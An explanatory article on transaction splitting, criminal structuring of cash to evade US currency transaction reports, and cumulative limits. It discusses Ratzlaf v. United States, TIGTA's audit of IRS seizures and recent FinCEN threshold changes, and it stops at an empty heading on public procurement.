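# Transaction splitting, structuring and cumulative limits

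## Why thresholds exist and how splitting defeats them

A threshold is an amount at which a rule begins to apply. Payments and purchases below it go through with little scrutiny, but above it someone has to approve the payment, invite competing bids, file a report or prove who they are. Banks, companies and governments all use thresholds. The simplest kind is a per-transaction limit, which applies to each transaction without counting earlier ones.

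Splitting exploits thresholds that check each transaction without counting earlier ones. It divides what is in substance one payment, purchase or action into parts that each fall below the threshold, so the rule never applies even though the whole would have triggered it. Depending on the setting, splitting may breach an office policy or be a crime. The best-known criminal form is structuring, the offence of arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. The usual remedy is a cumulative limit, which caps the running total of a set of transactions until a stated reset.

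### Why only large transactions get a check

Checking a transaction takes staff time, and how much depends little on the amount. A manager may spend as long comparing an $80 invoice with a contract as an $80,000 one. An older version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, noted that verifying that the price of a very small purchase is reasonable may cost more than it saves.

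The US government's purchase cards, which let ordinary staff buy small items without going through a contracting office, rest on the same reasoning. In 1996 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Acquisition Reform* that cards could halve the labour and payment-processing costs of small purchases. *Optimizing Procurement* (Agha, Casken and Hinson, 2025) cites an estimate from a 2016 article that cards save about $1.7 billion a year. Agha, Casken and Hinson, who are naval officers, argue for a higher card threshold but concede that it would also create more room for fraud. Their own calculation assumes a saving of $70 per transaction.

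A sensible threshold might come from comparing that $70 with the loss a check prevents. Suppose a check costs $70 and prevents an average loss of 1% of the amount it covers (the 1% is invented). The check then pays for itself on transactions above $7,000 and loses money on smaller ones. A higher loss rate lowers the break-even point, and a more expensive check raises it.

Officials disagree about where that point lies. In May 2017, the Interior Department told GAO that documenting requests and prior approvals for card purchases, as GAO had recommended, would cost taxpayers more than it saved. *Government Purchase Cards* records GAO's reply that agencies could approve broad but not unlimited classes of purchase in advance. That is a reasonable compromise, since one approval can cover many small purchases as long as somebody has set its limits.

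The second reason for thresholds is that a small share of transactions carries most of the value. CHAPS, the same-day system for high-value sterling payments, handles 0.4% of the number of UK payments and 91% of their value, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. The *Annual summary of payment clearing statistics 2025* (2026) reports about 53 million CHAPS payments worth £93.9 trillion, compared with 6.86 billion payments worth £6.05 trillion, or about £880 each, through Bacs, which carries direct debits and direct credits. Checking every CHAPS payment would therefore cover about 94% of the money in the two systems, and covering the 6% that moves through Bacs would take about 130 times as many checks.

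CHAPS payments are similarly lopsided. The Bank of England gives an average payment of £1.7 million and a median of £4,668, and 94% of payments are for £1 million or less. In a set of 100 payments with this distribution, worth £170 million, the smallest 50 would total at most about £0.2 million and the next 44 at most £44 million. The remaining six must total at least £125 million, nearly three quarters of the value, so checking only payments above £1 million would cover 6% of payments and most of the money.

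Small purchases can add up to large sums. US government card purchases of under $3,500 each totaled $19 billion in 2015, according to *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape but Not Spending*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). At under $3,500 each, that is more than 5.4 million purchases. POGO's complaint, less serious than theft, was that agencies missed discounts because they didn't study what they bought.

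The break-even calculation also implicitly assumes that the threshold does not affect transaction sizes. People who know the threshold can split large transactions into amounts below it, and then the transactions below the threshold are no longer a fair sample of small business.

### Four kinds of threshold

An approval threshold is the amount above which a payment needs a second person's approval. For example, a clerk may pay invoices of up to $10,000, but a manager must sign for anything larger. Here, it is insiders who have a reason to split payments, either to hide fraud or just because they are in a hurry.

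A competitive tendering threshold is the amount above which a buyer must seek rival offers. The two main US federal thresholds both rose on October 1, 2025, according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025). The micro-purchase threshold, below which a buyer can generally go straight to one supplier, rose from $10,000 to $15,000. The simplified acquisition threshold, up to which lighter procedures are available, rose from $250,000 to $350,000. The increases are part of an inflation adjustment that regulators make every five years so that rising prices do not subject ever smaller purchases to the heavier procedures.

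A reporting threshold is the amount above which an institution must tell an authority about a transaction, though the transaction can still go ahead. US financial institutions must file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash dealings exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and had not changed it as of September 2026. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023 if it had risen with inflation, and that this would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Institutions filed roughly 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's search portal. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems, so the portal figure understates use, but GAO still concluded that most reports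 go unused. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (September 2026), the Treasury Secretary told Congress that his department is working on higher thresholds.

A customer authentication threshold is the amount above which a payer must prove their identity again. For example, a shopper taps a card to buy a sandwich but types a PIN to buy a television. The person who gains from keeping payments below the threshold is usually a thief using someone else's card, and the check protects the customer rather than the customer's employer or the state.

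*Splitting Purchases* (2025), a two-page notice from the Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General in Florida, reports that recent audits found employees dividing purchases to get around policy. It lists the requirements they may be avoiding: competitive bids or quotes, review by senior management or elected commissioners, purchase orders, and the single-transaction or monthly limits on purchasing cards. The notice gives no count of cases, so it shows that splitting occurs but offers little evidence of how common it is.

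### One invoice, three payments

Suppose a company owes a supplier $24,000 on one invoice, and its clerks need a manager's approval for any payment over $10,000. Instead of making a single payment, a clerk pays $8,000 on each of June 1, 2 and 3. Each payment is under the limit, so the supplier receives the full $24,000 without a manager reviewing the invoice.

Now the company sets a cumulative limit of $15,000 per supplier per 30 days. The payment system adds each new request to what that supplier has already received in the period and holds any request that would take the total above $15,000.

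| Request | Amount | $10,000 limit per payment | Supplier's total if paid | $15,000 limit per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | $8,000 | Passes | $8,000 | Passes |
| June 2 | $8,000 | Passes | $16,000 | Stopped |
| June 3 | $8,000 | Passes | $16,000 | Stopped |

The cumulative limit stops the second payment because that payment would raise the total from $8,000 to $16,000. The June 3 request is stopped for the same reason, since the June 2 payment never went out. A stopped request need not be refused and would naturally go to the manager who should have seen the invoice at the start. By then, $8,000 has been paid without approval, and the limit does not recover it.

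If a rule applies only to payments above a threshold *T*, an amount *A* must be split into at least *A*/*T* payments, rounded up, to avoid it. With a $10,000 threshold, $24,000 takes three payments (2.4, rounded up). If the rule also applies to payments exactly at the threshold, each payment must be smaller than *T*, and an amount that divides exactly needs one more payment, so $20,000 takes three instead of two. Lowering the threshold to $5,000 raises the minimum for $24,000 to five payments, but it also sends many more honest invoices to the manager, which is the extra work the threshold was meant to avoid.

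Nothing in this formula limits *A*. With only a per-transaction limit, a payer can move *n* × *T* in *n* payments, for any *n*. One $10,000 payment a day comes to $3.6 million in 360 days, and every payment is within the rule. A cumulative limit of *C* per period caps the total over *k* consecutive periods at *k* × *C*. At $15,000 per 30 days, one supplier can receive at most $180,000 in the same 360 days without a manager's approval, which is a twentieth of the earlier figure but still a large sum. The $24,000 itself could go out unapproved across two periods, so the limit caps the rate of unapproved spending, but the total can still grow over time.

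In the example, the 30 days are the window, the period over which the system adds transactions together. A window can follow the calendar or move with each payment (How cumulative and velocity limits count). The supplier is the aggregation key, which is whatever the system groups transactions by before adding them. The key could also be an account, a person or a team. A velocity limit is a cap on the number or total value of transactions within a window. Some limits are both cumulative and velocity limits, such as $15,000 per 30 days. A cap of five payments a day is only a velocity limit, and a lifetime budget of $15,000 is a cumulative limit with no window.

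Two requests can also exceed a limit by arriving together. If two clerks each ask to pay the supplier $8,000 at the same moment, and the system reads a total of zero for both, it approves both and $16,000 goes out despite a $15,000 limit. The later payment relies on a stale authorization, an approval acted on after the total that justified it has changed. The standard protection is a reservation, in which the system sets the $8,000 aside from the limit when it approves the payment, before anyone carries it out. An action's charge is the amount by which it reduces what remains of a cumulative limit. For a payment, the charge is normally the sum paid, but for other kinds of action somebody has to decide what it should be.

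Splitting can leave a trace in the records even where no cumulative limit operates. One such trace is bunching, an excess of transactions just below a threshold compared with what a smooth distribution would show. If a company with a $10,000 threshold has 60 payments between $9,000 and $10,000 and only 12 between $10,000 and $11,000, ordinary variation in prices is unlikely to explain the difference. Bunching is evidence about the payments as a group, and some of the 60 will be honest.

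### Instalments, separate purchases and salami fraud

Dividing a payment is often lawful and sensible. A builder may take $24,000 for a job as three payments of $8,000, one at each stage of the work. This isn't splitting, because the responsible person approved the $24,000 before the first payment went out, so the threshold applied to the full amount. The older FAR text had a formal version of this advance approval, called bulk funding, in which a contracting officer received authority to spend against a stated lump sum for a stated period and didn't need to seek funds for each purchase. Schwabe's *Part 13—Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old rules with their 2025 replacement, shows both that passage and the current ban on dividing requirements worth more than the simplified acquisition threshold "merely to" qualify for the lighter procedures.

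The words "merely to" make the buyer's purpose decisive, but a payment record doesn't show purpose. An office might order $8,000 of furniture from a supplier on June 1 and, after a burst pipe, another $8,000 on June 20. These purchases meet separate needs, but their ledger entries look much like those of a split order, and the $15,000 cumulative limit would still stop the second. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General treats similar purchases from one supplier just under a limit as a red flag. This is appropriate because such purchases are a reason to question the buyer but only weak evidence of splitting until the buyer answers.

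Entries that look different can also serve one purpose. The Palm Beach notice mentions separate contracts for labour and materials on one project, each below the limit and together above it. A rule could treat these as linked transactions, meaning transactions that count as one because of a shared origin, destination or purpose. The federal definition of a micro-purchase takes this approach by referring to the aggregate amount of an acquisition, according to GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from the government's charge-card programme. A $24,000 acquisition is therefore not a micro-purchase even if the buyer pays for it in three card transactions of $8,000. A card system that only checks each transaction against the $15,000 limit would accept all three.

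"Salami" fraud looks similar to splitting but works differently. The thief takes sums so small that no one misses them, for instance by rounding down the interest on every account at a bank and collecting the fractions of a cent. One cent from each of a million accounts is $10,000. This can succeed even where there is no threshold, because it relies on customers not bothering about a cent, and there was never a single large payment to divide. The splitter's $24,000, by contrast, may be a debt that the company really owed. A cumulative limit can catch salami fraud only if the aggregation key is the receiving account, which would show the full $10,000, rather than the victim's account, which would show a loss of one cent.

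Any remedy for splitting therefore has to specify which transactions to add together and over what period. US cash reporting rules have specified both since 1987, when the Treasury told institutions to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Even so, some institutions told GAO that the requirements for adding transactions together were sometimes unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were of no use to them.

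## Structuring: splitting cash to avoid a report

Under the 1987 rule, a bank adds together a customer's cash transactions within one business day. If a customer deposits $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday, the bank does not have to file a currency transaction report, even though the total is $18,000. US law addresses this gap by making it a crime, since 1986, to arrange cash transactions in order to avoid the report, rather than by adding up cash over a longer period. Whether the two deposits are legal therefore depends on why the customer made two instead of one.

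### The report and the one-day total

The reporting requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed because criminals were increasingly using banks. Section 5313 of title 31 of the US Code requires financial institutions to report cash transactions in amounts and circumstances set by the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary chose amounts of more than $10,000, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that the Secretary could have required customers to report too, but put the duty on the institution alone. A customer who stays below the threshold therefore breaks no reporting duty of his own, which is why the government needed a separate offence.

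Section 1010.313, reproduced in eCFR's *Aggregation*, sets out when a bank must add cash transactions together. The bank counts all its domestic branches as one institution. It adds up the cash transactions that it knows to be by or on behalf of the same person in one business day, keeping cash coming in separate from cash going out. If either total exceeds $10,000, the bank treats the transactions as one and files a report. Night, weekend and holiday deposits count towards the next business day, according to the rule's text in FindLaw's *Aggregation*. The rule does not cover casinos. The examples below use invented amounts.

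| One customer's cash, all of it known to the bank | Daily totals | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 in at one branch and $5,000 in at another on Monday | $11,000 in | Yes |
| $6,000 in and $5,000 out on Monday | $6,000 in, $5,000 out | No |
| $6,000 in on Saturday and $5,000 in on Monday | $11,000 in, all on Monday | Yes |
| $9,000 in on Monday and $9,000 in on Tuesday | $9,000 in on each day | No |

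The requirement that the bank know the transactions are connected matters most when several people handle the cash. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, ruled on a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money transfer company and, later that day, $7,000 to another agent for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN began with what the financial institution knew, so the agents' ignorance was not decisive.

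Common ownership raises a similar difficulty. FinCEN issued guidance on businesses that share an owner after a ruling about a man with three incorporated companies who habitually used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. Whether to count separate legal persons together is a question of which aggregation key to use. The same question arises with schemes that use many depositors and with the European rules on linked transactions (What counts as one transaction).

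### What a prosecutor must prove

Before 1986, prosecutors used general laws against deceiving the government to charge people who split cash. In the leading case, a man bought about 21 cashier's cheques (cheques drawn on a bank's own funds), each for less than $10,000 and together worth roughly $185,200. He used several names, some of them false. A federal appeals court upheld the use of the deception law against him. Other appeals courts refused to apply it to similar conduct, some because customers had no legal duty not to split transactions. Congress settled the disagreement by adding section 5324 to the Bank Secrecy Act.

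The section bans three acts when done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules: causing an institution to miss a report, causing it to file a false or incomplete one, and structuring a transaction. It also bans attempting any of these or helping someone else to structure. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, extends to evasion of special orders that the Treasury issues for particular areas.

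Under the regulations, structuring can involve one or more transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Dividing a sum of more than $10,000 is the obvious example, but the total need not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day. Ordinary transactions become structuring when their purpose is to evade the report.

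The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), summarised the elements of the offence in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The government must show that the person:

1. engaged in acts of structuring;
2. knew that financial institutions had a legal duty to report cash transactions of more than $10,000; and
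3. acted with the intent to evade that report.

The government does not have to show that the money came from crime or that the person knew structuring was illegal. In a criminal trial, it must prove the elements beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil forfeiture, a lawsuit to take property that requires no conviction, it only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. To seize the money initially, it needs a warrant based on probable cause, an even lower standard.

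*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, FindLaw's copy of the same statute, sets an ordinary maximum of five years in prison. This rises to ten years, and the maximum fine doubles, if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

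On the evening of October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back on the due date with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

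The banks also told Ratzlaf that they had to report cash transactions above $10,000. He bought cashier's cheques for $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when the staff said that this would require a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight of these cheques. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more, and he and his wife bought another five within a week.

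Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring but did not claim that the cash came from crime. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but did not have to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, the court sentenced him to prison and a fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

On January 11, 1994, the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion rests mainly on the word "willfully". At that time the criminal penalty for structuring was in a separate section, 5322, which applied to anyone "willfully violating" the cash reporting laws. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if that purpose were enough for a conviction. Appeals courts had read the same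 word in related offences, such as failing to declare cash at the border, to require an intention to break the law, and Ginsburg saw no reason to read it differently here. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his structuring was unlawful.

The government had argued that structuring is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it has a bad purpose. Ginsburg replied that someone might make small deposits for other reasons, such as fear that a report would attract burglars or a wish to hide money from a former spouse. She also pointed to thresholds that people may lawfully avoid. An 1862 law put a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court had said in 1873 that a person could write two $10 cheques instead. When Ratzlaf's case was decided, a taxpayer could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift.

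Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought the tax examples were irrelevant. Tax law uses thresholds to influence behaviour, so it allows for people arranging their affairs around them. A person who evades a cash report withholds the information that the rule exists to collect. Blackmun also argued that structurers have fair notice, since by definition they know that the government regulates large cash transactions. A Senate committee had written in 1986 that using $18,000 to buy two $9,000 cheques in order to prevent a report would be an offence, without mentioning any need to know the law.

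The two sides also disagreed about how hard the new element would be to prove. Blackmun predicted that it would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries can infer knowledge from conduct, and cited a case in which notices about the reporting rule had helped to convict a traveller. Notices at bank counters might have helped to prove knowledge in structuring cases too, but in 1989 the Treasury withdrew its 1988 proposal to make banks tell customers about the offence.

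Ginsburg probably read the statute more accurately, though Blackmun probably had a better sense of what Congress wanted. She had written that Congress could drop the willfulness requirement, and it did so later in 1994. TIGTA says the change removed the word "willfully" from section 5324, but the word had been in the penalty section. Section 5324 now has its own penalty clause, without that word. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, an archived guide for prosecutors, still gives the Court's 1994 test, so a reader could easily mistake it for current law. Ratzlaf had admitted that he split the cash, knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid a report, which is all a jury would need to find today.

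### Three hard cases

Ginsburg's best example is a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, because she knows that the IRS can see currency transaction reports and wants to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Her money is lawful and she may have paid all her taxes. At oral argument, the government accepted that she could be prosecuted unless an exemption applied. Blackmun doubted this because someone with genuine business reasons for frequent deposits is not structuring. He was right about that, but the shop owner makes her second trip to avoid the report. After the 1994 change, not knowing about the offence would not help her.

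Small differences in motive can therefore decide the case. If she splits the takings because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash in transit, she lacks the intent to evade a report, but she is in trouble if she splits them because the form is a nuisance. TIGTA's auditors listed the "hassle" of filling out forms among the reasonable explanations that owners gave, along with bank fees and personal safety. Avoiding hassle is fair mitigation but looks weak as a defence, since a person who keeps transactions below $10,000 so that nobody has to fill out the form has come close to admitting the third element.

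Suppose a café takes in about $9,000 every day and the owner deposits it every evening. Over 250 working days the bank receives $2.25 million in cash and files no report. The owner commits no offence, even if he knows exactly where the threshold is, because he isn't splitting up cash or trying to evade a report. His account would still look suspicious. TIGTA reviewed documents from 235 seizure cases, and 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. The documents for 68 of the cases (29%) also listed some transactions above $10,000, which suggests that those customers were not always concerned about reports. Similarly, if the café takes in $11,000 on a good day and the owner deposits all of it, he probably doesn't care about the threshold. If he regularly deposits $9,500 and holds the rest back until the next day, he would need to explain why.

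The last case is an attempt that fails. A customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, hoping to avoid a report. The bank adds the two together and files one, usually without the customer's knowledge. The Justice Department calls this "imperfect structuring", and TIGTA found that banks had filed such reports in 87 of the 235 cases (37%). The government loses no information about the transactions in such cases, but the customer still commits the offence, because section 5324 covers attempts. This is sensible, since the customer's conduct is the same whether or not the bank connects the deposits. However, the 1986 Senate report said it would not be an offence to split an amount that no bank would have to report, such as turning $2,000 into four transactions of $500.

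### Punishing evasion when the money is lawful

The argument for punishing evasion itself is that the reporting rule would otherwise be close to voluntary. A threshold with a one-day window is easy to avoid, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid it. If the government had to prove that the money was criminal before it could act, it would already need to know what the report was supposed to help it find out. Before 1986, Congress had seen courts let some splitters go because no law forbade what they had done.

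The objection is that the report is only a means to an end. According to TIGTA, the reporting rules exist to give the government tools against criminal behaviour, not merely to be enforced. When a restaurant owner splits lawful takings, investigators would have learned little of value from the missing report. A small penalty for withholding it might be reasonable, but forfeiture can take all the money involved.

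TIGTA set out to discover how often the law catches people like the restaurant owner. Its auditors drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 IRS investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized assets by a civil process, mainly for structuring. They set aside five that did not fit and 23 in which they could not determine where the money came from. Of the remaining 278 cases, 26 involved illegal money or some other illegal activity. The auditors found no evidence of either in the other 252 (91%).

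Businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, accounted for 210 of those 252 cases. The IRS established tax violations in 21. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline for filing its complaint.

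Agents usually interviewed owners only after the seizure, which made it hard for owners to explain themselves. This was true of 210 of the 229 interviews for which TIGTA obtained records. The judge who signed the warrant had therefore usually seen a list of transactions but no explanation for them. Agents first advised the owner of rights such as the right to remain silent in only five interviews. In 54 cases, owners gave explanations that could have been checked, such as insurance limits or cash withdrawn to buy stock. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanations.

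Most of the seizures may still have been lawful. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping below $10,000 on purpose. These admissions fall slightly short of proof, since a person who knows about the form may stay below $10,000 for insurance reasons. Only 39 owners (17%) said that they wanted to keep their transactions from the government. The share of cases with a solid admission of intent therefore lies somewhere between 17% and 62%, and in a large minority the interview alone did not establish the intent that the law requires.

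The 91% figure covers civil seizures in which structuring was the main ground, and cases against drug dealers may well rest on money laundering charges instead, so it cannot be read as the share of all structured cash that is lawful. Finding no evidence of crime also does not establish that there was none, and the auditors themselves thought that many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance. The audit does show that the programme missed its own target, since the IRS had described its purpose as disrupting criminal enterprises.

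Money may have influenced which cases the government pursued. Agencies that help with an investigation can ask for a share of what the government forfeits. Of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million (44%) went to other agencies, nearly all of them state and local. TIGTA also reported that some federal prosecutors' offices promoted "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the funds early, negotiated a settlement and moved on to other cases.

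Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that his agents had never violated the structuring laws, which apply to both legal and illegal money. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes his letter. TIGTA agreed with him about the law, so the dispute was about how the IRS should use its power. In October 2014, shortly before a *New York Times* article about the seizures, the agency had already decided to stop pursuing forfeiture of lawful money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

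Starting in June 2016, the IRS also sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to petition for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. TIGTA wanted it to return the money in the 231 cases without waiting for petitions, because some owners might be reluctant to deal with the government again. This seems right, since the IRS already had the files it needed.

Critics wanted a statute because the IRS could reverse its own policy. On April 3, 2017, four days after the audit came out, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit IRS seizures for structuring (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress enacted its main provisions in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal a different crime. The agency must also try to notify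 owners within 30 days, and they can ask for a prompt court hearing. These limits apply to the IRS and do not change the offence, so the café owner who holds back $1,500 to avoid a report can still go to prison, even though the IRS can no longer take his money for that alone.

### Suspicious activity reports

Structuring is detected mainly through suspicious activity reports, which institutions send to FinCEN when they have reason to think that a customer is breaking the law. An institution must report suspected structuring when the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. For money services businesses, which include money transmitters and cheque cashers, the threshold can be as low as $2,000. The institution normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or up to 60 if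 it cannot identify a suspect.

These reports can cover cash split across several days, which the one-day total misses. A bank that considers $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday together can report the pair as suspicious, though neither day requires a currency transaction report. The bank can compare transactions over any period its staff or software can review, but they have to judge which ones belong together. That flexibility is useful against splitting, but it also means that two banks may treat the same customer differently.

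*31 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 103* reproduces a June 1988 Treasury ruling about a customer who comes in every day and buys between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's cheques with cash, so the daily total never passes $10,000. A teller notices that the customer tries to use different tellers. Under the present rule the bank should report this customer. The changes of teller matter more than the amounts, because the café owner has no reason to avoid any teller.

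FinCEN and four banking regulators drew roughly this distinction in guidance issued in October 2025. They said that transactions at or near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The institution must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules. They added that the guidance did not change any legal requirement, that institutions should still have programmes designed to detect structuring, and that automated monitoring remains acceptable.

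If the law did not change, the guidance presumably matters because banks had been reporting on amounts alone to be safe. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial crime, had called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The guidance is also linked to the seizures, because TIGTA found that most of the structuring investigations began with teams that read Bank Secrecy Act data to choose cases. A report about a café's regular $9,000 deposits could start an investigation, so fewer such reports should mean fewer innocent owners investigated.

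The same guidance says that an institution need not document a decision not to file. That will save work, but it removes a record that an investigator could use later. If a bank clears a customer in March and police arrest him in November, nobody may be able to tell whether the bank considered the pattern or missed it. The guidance also says that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a report, which earlier guidance had led many banks to do every 90 days.

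Suspicious activity reports work less well when cash moves among institutions. Each bank that sold Ratzlaf a cheque saw only one unremarkable $9,500 purchase. The banks where he cancelled purchases were better placed to report him, because the rule covers attempted transactions and a customer who gives up two cheques on hearing about a report has shown that he wants to avoid it. Tellers' memories of such moments are valuable evidence, and investigators had used interviews with bank employees in 93 of the 235 cases whose documents TIGTA reviewed. Cash deposit machines have no teller to remember how a customer behaved, which became a problem for Commonwealth Bank of Australia (Cumulative limits on cards and deposit machines).

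### How many reports, and who reads them

GAO's count of currency transaction reports works out to nearly 17 million a year, or about 46,000 a day. Agencies opened only a small share of them through the Treasury's portal, but that was still some 9 million reports in ten years. The 9 million figure understates use and does not measure how often a report helped to solve a case.

Opponents of the present system focus more on its cost. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in June 2026 Warren Davidson and other House Republicans wrote to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector an estimated $59 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole Act, including customer identification and monitoring, so it can't be divided by the number of currency transaction reports to find the cost of each one. Higher thresholds would save only part of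 that amount.

Convictions for structuring are rare by comparison. TRAC, a research group that collects federal court data, lists four convictions under section 5324 in fiscal year 2026 on its page *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The count may cover only part of the year and may omit cases where structuring was a secondary charge. Even so, structuring cases are too few to justify millions of reports, so anyone defending the $10,000 threshold has to rely on deterrence and the reports' value in other investigations.

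### Moving the threshold

The Treasury has recently set a much lower reporting threshold in a few places and plans to raise it everywhere else.

FinCEN set the lower threshold first, in a March 2025 geographic targeting order, a temporary rule that adds reporting duties in a particular area. FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the southwest border, in California and Texas, to report cash transactions of more than $200 and verify the customer's identity. Its stated aim was to fight drug cartels. Businesses challenged the order in federal court. One court temporarily blocked it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025).

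FinCEN replaced the order in September 2025 with a version that starts at $1,000, and has renewed it twice because such orders last at most 180 days. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 in parts of five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico. Court injunctions still exempt some Texas businesses. Businesses file the ordinary currency transaction report. The filing software may warn that the amount is below $10,000, and FinCEN tells businesses to ignore the warning.

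A single payment of $9,000 in cash does not trigger the ordinary report, but under the border order a person would need ten payments to keep each one below $1,000. Section 5324 also makes it a crime to split payments to avoid the border reports. FinCEN encourages businesses to file a suspicious activity report on anyone who seems to be doing this, even when the amount is too small to require one. The lower threshold means that far more ordinary customers, such as people sending wages to their families, have to show identification and have their transactions reported to the government.

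Another attempt to lower thresholds ended in November 2026. Financial institutions must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the travel rule, pass identifying information along with the money. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, and FinCEN proposed a matching change to the travel rule. Both changes would also have applied to cryptocurrency. *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) reported FinCEN's announcement on November 6 that it had dropped the plan. The withdrawal took effect on November 9 and left both thresholds at $3,000, according to *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

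One argument for raising the $10,000 threshold is inflation. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told bank regulators that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes when the Treasury first set the figure. In July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed Gacki to raise it. She said the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership", but the department had left them out of a related rule proposal (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

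Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the threshold increases would also take account of how long a bank has known its customer. He wanted to relieve community banks in particular. He gave no figure or date in the exchanges that PYMNTS reported. The committee's chairman said a Treasury report to Congress on the thresholds was already five years late.

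Raising the reporting threshold for long-standing customers would help the café owner, whose bank has handled his $9,000 deposits for years and could then accept $11,000 in a day without reporting it. It would also make old accounts more useful to criminals, who might buy or borrow them, and tellers would need to know each customer's threshold.

Raising the threshold for everyone would do more to prevent cases like the ones TIGTA reviewed. The offence is tied to the reporting requirement, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 to avoid a report at $10,000 would have nothing to evade if the threshold were about $72,880, GAO's inflation-adjusted figure for 2023. But a higher threshold would also make large sums easier to split. Splitting Ratzlaf's $100,000 in cash would have taken eleven of his $9,500 cheques under the $10,000 threshold, but only two cheques under a $72,880 threshold.

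## Split purchases and contracts in public buying

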